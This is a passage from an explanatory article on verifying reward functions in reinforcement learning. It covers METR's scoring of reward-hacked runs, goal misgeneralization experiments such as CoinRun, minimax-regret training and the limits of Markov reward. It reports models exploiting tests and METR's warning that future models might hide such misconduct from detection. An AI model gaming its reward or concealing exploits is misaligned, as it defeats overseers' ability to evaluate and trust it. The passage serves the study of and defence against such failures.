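|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to review and approve the post, but METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

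The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 20 entirely because of the scoring rule. Each rule is a separate reward with its own Bellman fixed point, and a policy trained on "the tests pass" could satisfy its Bellman equation perfectly using exploits. METR's figures come from an evaluation, so they are not evidence about which reward OpenAI used in training, but they show that the choice of reward can matter far more than any residual an operator would worry about. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so part of the intended reward may be in text that isn't part of the scoring program's input.

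### A correct reward that the policy stops pursuing

In the failures described so far, the policy does well on a reward that is wrong. A policy can also learn from a correct reward and then pursue something else when conditions change. Langosco and colleagues, who gave the first experimental demonstrations, call this *goal misgeneralization*. They distinguish it by the policy's poor performance, under the new conditions, on the reward that trained it.

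Suppose the coded rewards in the fork are right, but the two ends swap places after training, so that the reward is 0.40 at s_R and 0.59 at s_L. A policy that learned "go right" now loses 18.81. Its old critic still assigns s_R a value of 59, but the backup there is 0.40 + 0.99 × 59 = 58.81, so the residual is 0.19. A Bellman check would detect this failure in the new conditions but not in the training conditions. If the coded reward itself is wrong, the residual can be zero in both conditions.

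In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. In a game that rewards opening chests with keys, agents trained where keys were scarce went on collecting keys they could not use.

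The CoinRun critic had also learned to value the wall at the end of the level instead of the coin. It gave high values to positions near the end, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that the critic valued. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic's value was highest just before the wall.

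On the training levels, both habits lead to the coin, so a check there would find little. On a level without a coin at the wall, the critic predicts a reward that never arrives, which should produce a large TD error. The actor needs a separate check. Langosco and colleagues warn that it could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function, as π_L does at the fork.

Placing coins randomly in just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved goal generalization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere at test time.

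Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why small regret in training does not show that a policy pursues the intended goal. A policy might perfectly pursue a proxy, such as "go to the corner", when the true goal is to reach the cheese. It then loses return only on levels that distinguish the two goals. If these levels make up a share α of the training levels, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy's average regret is at most α. A guarantee that average regret is at most ε, whether from training or a certificate, therefore cannot rule out this policy when α is no larger than ε. For example, an operator who accepts a loss of 1 per cent of the largest return can approve a policy that ignores the cheese if no more than 1 per cent of training levels put the cheese away from the corner. If most levels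 in deployment do so, the policy may fail most of the time.

The remedy they study is to limit the agent's regret on the worst distribution of levels. If the regret is at most ε on that distribution, it is also at most ε in deployment, as long as the deployment levels belong to the set considered and the reward is correct on them. In practice, an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those.

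In two of three grid-world games, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels succeeded only when about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing ones. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the adversarial methods succeeded at 1 per cent. The strongest, which could edit levels and knew the best possible return on each, succeeded at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 per cent. Without that knowledge, it had to use the highest return seen so far instead. It then did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because agents rarely achieved a high return by chance. As with certificates, the difficulty is getting a reliable upper bound on what a better policy could earn.

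### Objectives that no Markov reward expresses

The bound with δ assumes that an intended reward exists, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. A Markov reward depends only on the current transition, as r does in the Bellman equation. The paper considers finite environments with a fixed discount factor and defines a task as a set of acceptable deterministic policies. A reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies are optimal from the starting state and all others are worse.

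One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. If the process alternates between the two states whatever the agent does, each policy's return is the sum of one contribution from each state. The two acceptable policies together use every action once in every state, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total return, so no reward can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

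Including the agent's memory in the state can solve this. If the state records the direction of the first move, a reward for repeating that direction expresses the grid task. But the critic then has to learn values over a larger state space, and rewards that depend on long histories quickly become impractical.

A designer also cannot use reward to express a preference about what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses Abel and colleagues' example of two policies that differ only in such a state and therefore have the same return under every reward.

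For small, known environments, a linear program can decide whether a suitable reward exists. It computes the discounted state visits of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from one of them by a single action, then searches for a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and the others worse. Abel and colleagues applied it to random tasks in environments with a few states and actions. In nearly all settings, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

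Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them. Someone who has confirmed that a reward is right in the simulator therefore has to confirm it again for deployment. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward signals together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies, but a check based on a single reward would then not be enough.

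### Evidence about the reward

To support the intended-reward claim, an operator would need the following evidence alongside a Bellman check.

- **A statement of the task that does not mention the code.** It should cover what the agent may not do as well as what it should achieve. For a small model of the environment, the linear program can test whether any Markov reward expresses it.
- **Human scores for the policy's own runs.** The people who score should not see the coded reward. If they score 10,000 independent state-action pairs drawn from the policy's occupancy, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error in the average overpayment to about 0.024 with 95 per cent confidence, or 2.4 in return at γ = 0.99. Scores for runs of plausible alternatives, such as a human expert, give some information about underpayment.
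- **More than one source of information about preferences.** Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, recover rewards from observed behaviour, but only if the reward of one action in every state is already known. At the fork, s_L and s_R have one action each, so the method would need the 0.40 and 0.59 as inputs. An expert who goes right might equally be collecting 18.81 for the turn itself and nothing afterwards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* explains how combining different kinds of data can remove some of this ambiguity.
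- **Tests that separate the goal from likely proxies.** These should move the coin, swap the ends of the fork or change whatever else stayed constant in training. The operator should run the actor in them and compute the residual there too.
- **An audit of high scores.** Someone should read the best-scoring runs for exploits and report results with and without them, as METR did. Few detected exploits are weak evidence on their own, because METR warns that a future model with less visible misconduct may have learned to evade detection.
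- **The exact reward used in training.** This includes clipping, bonuses and the version of any reward model. If the training reward contains extra terms, the operator should check whether they come from a potential.
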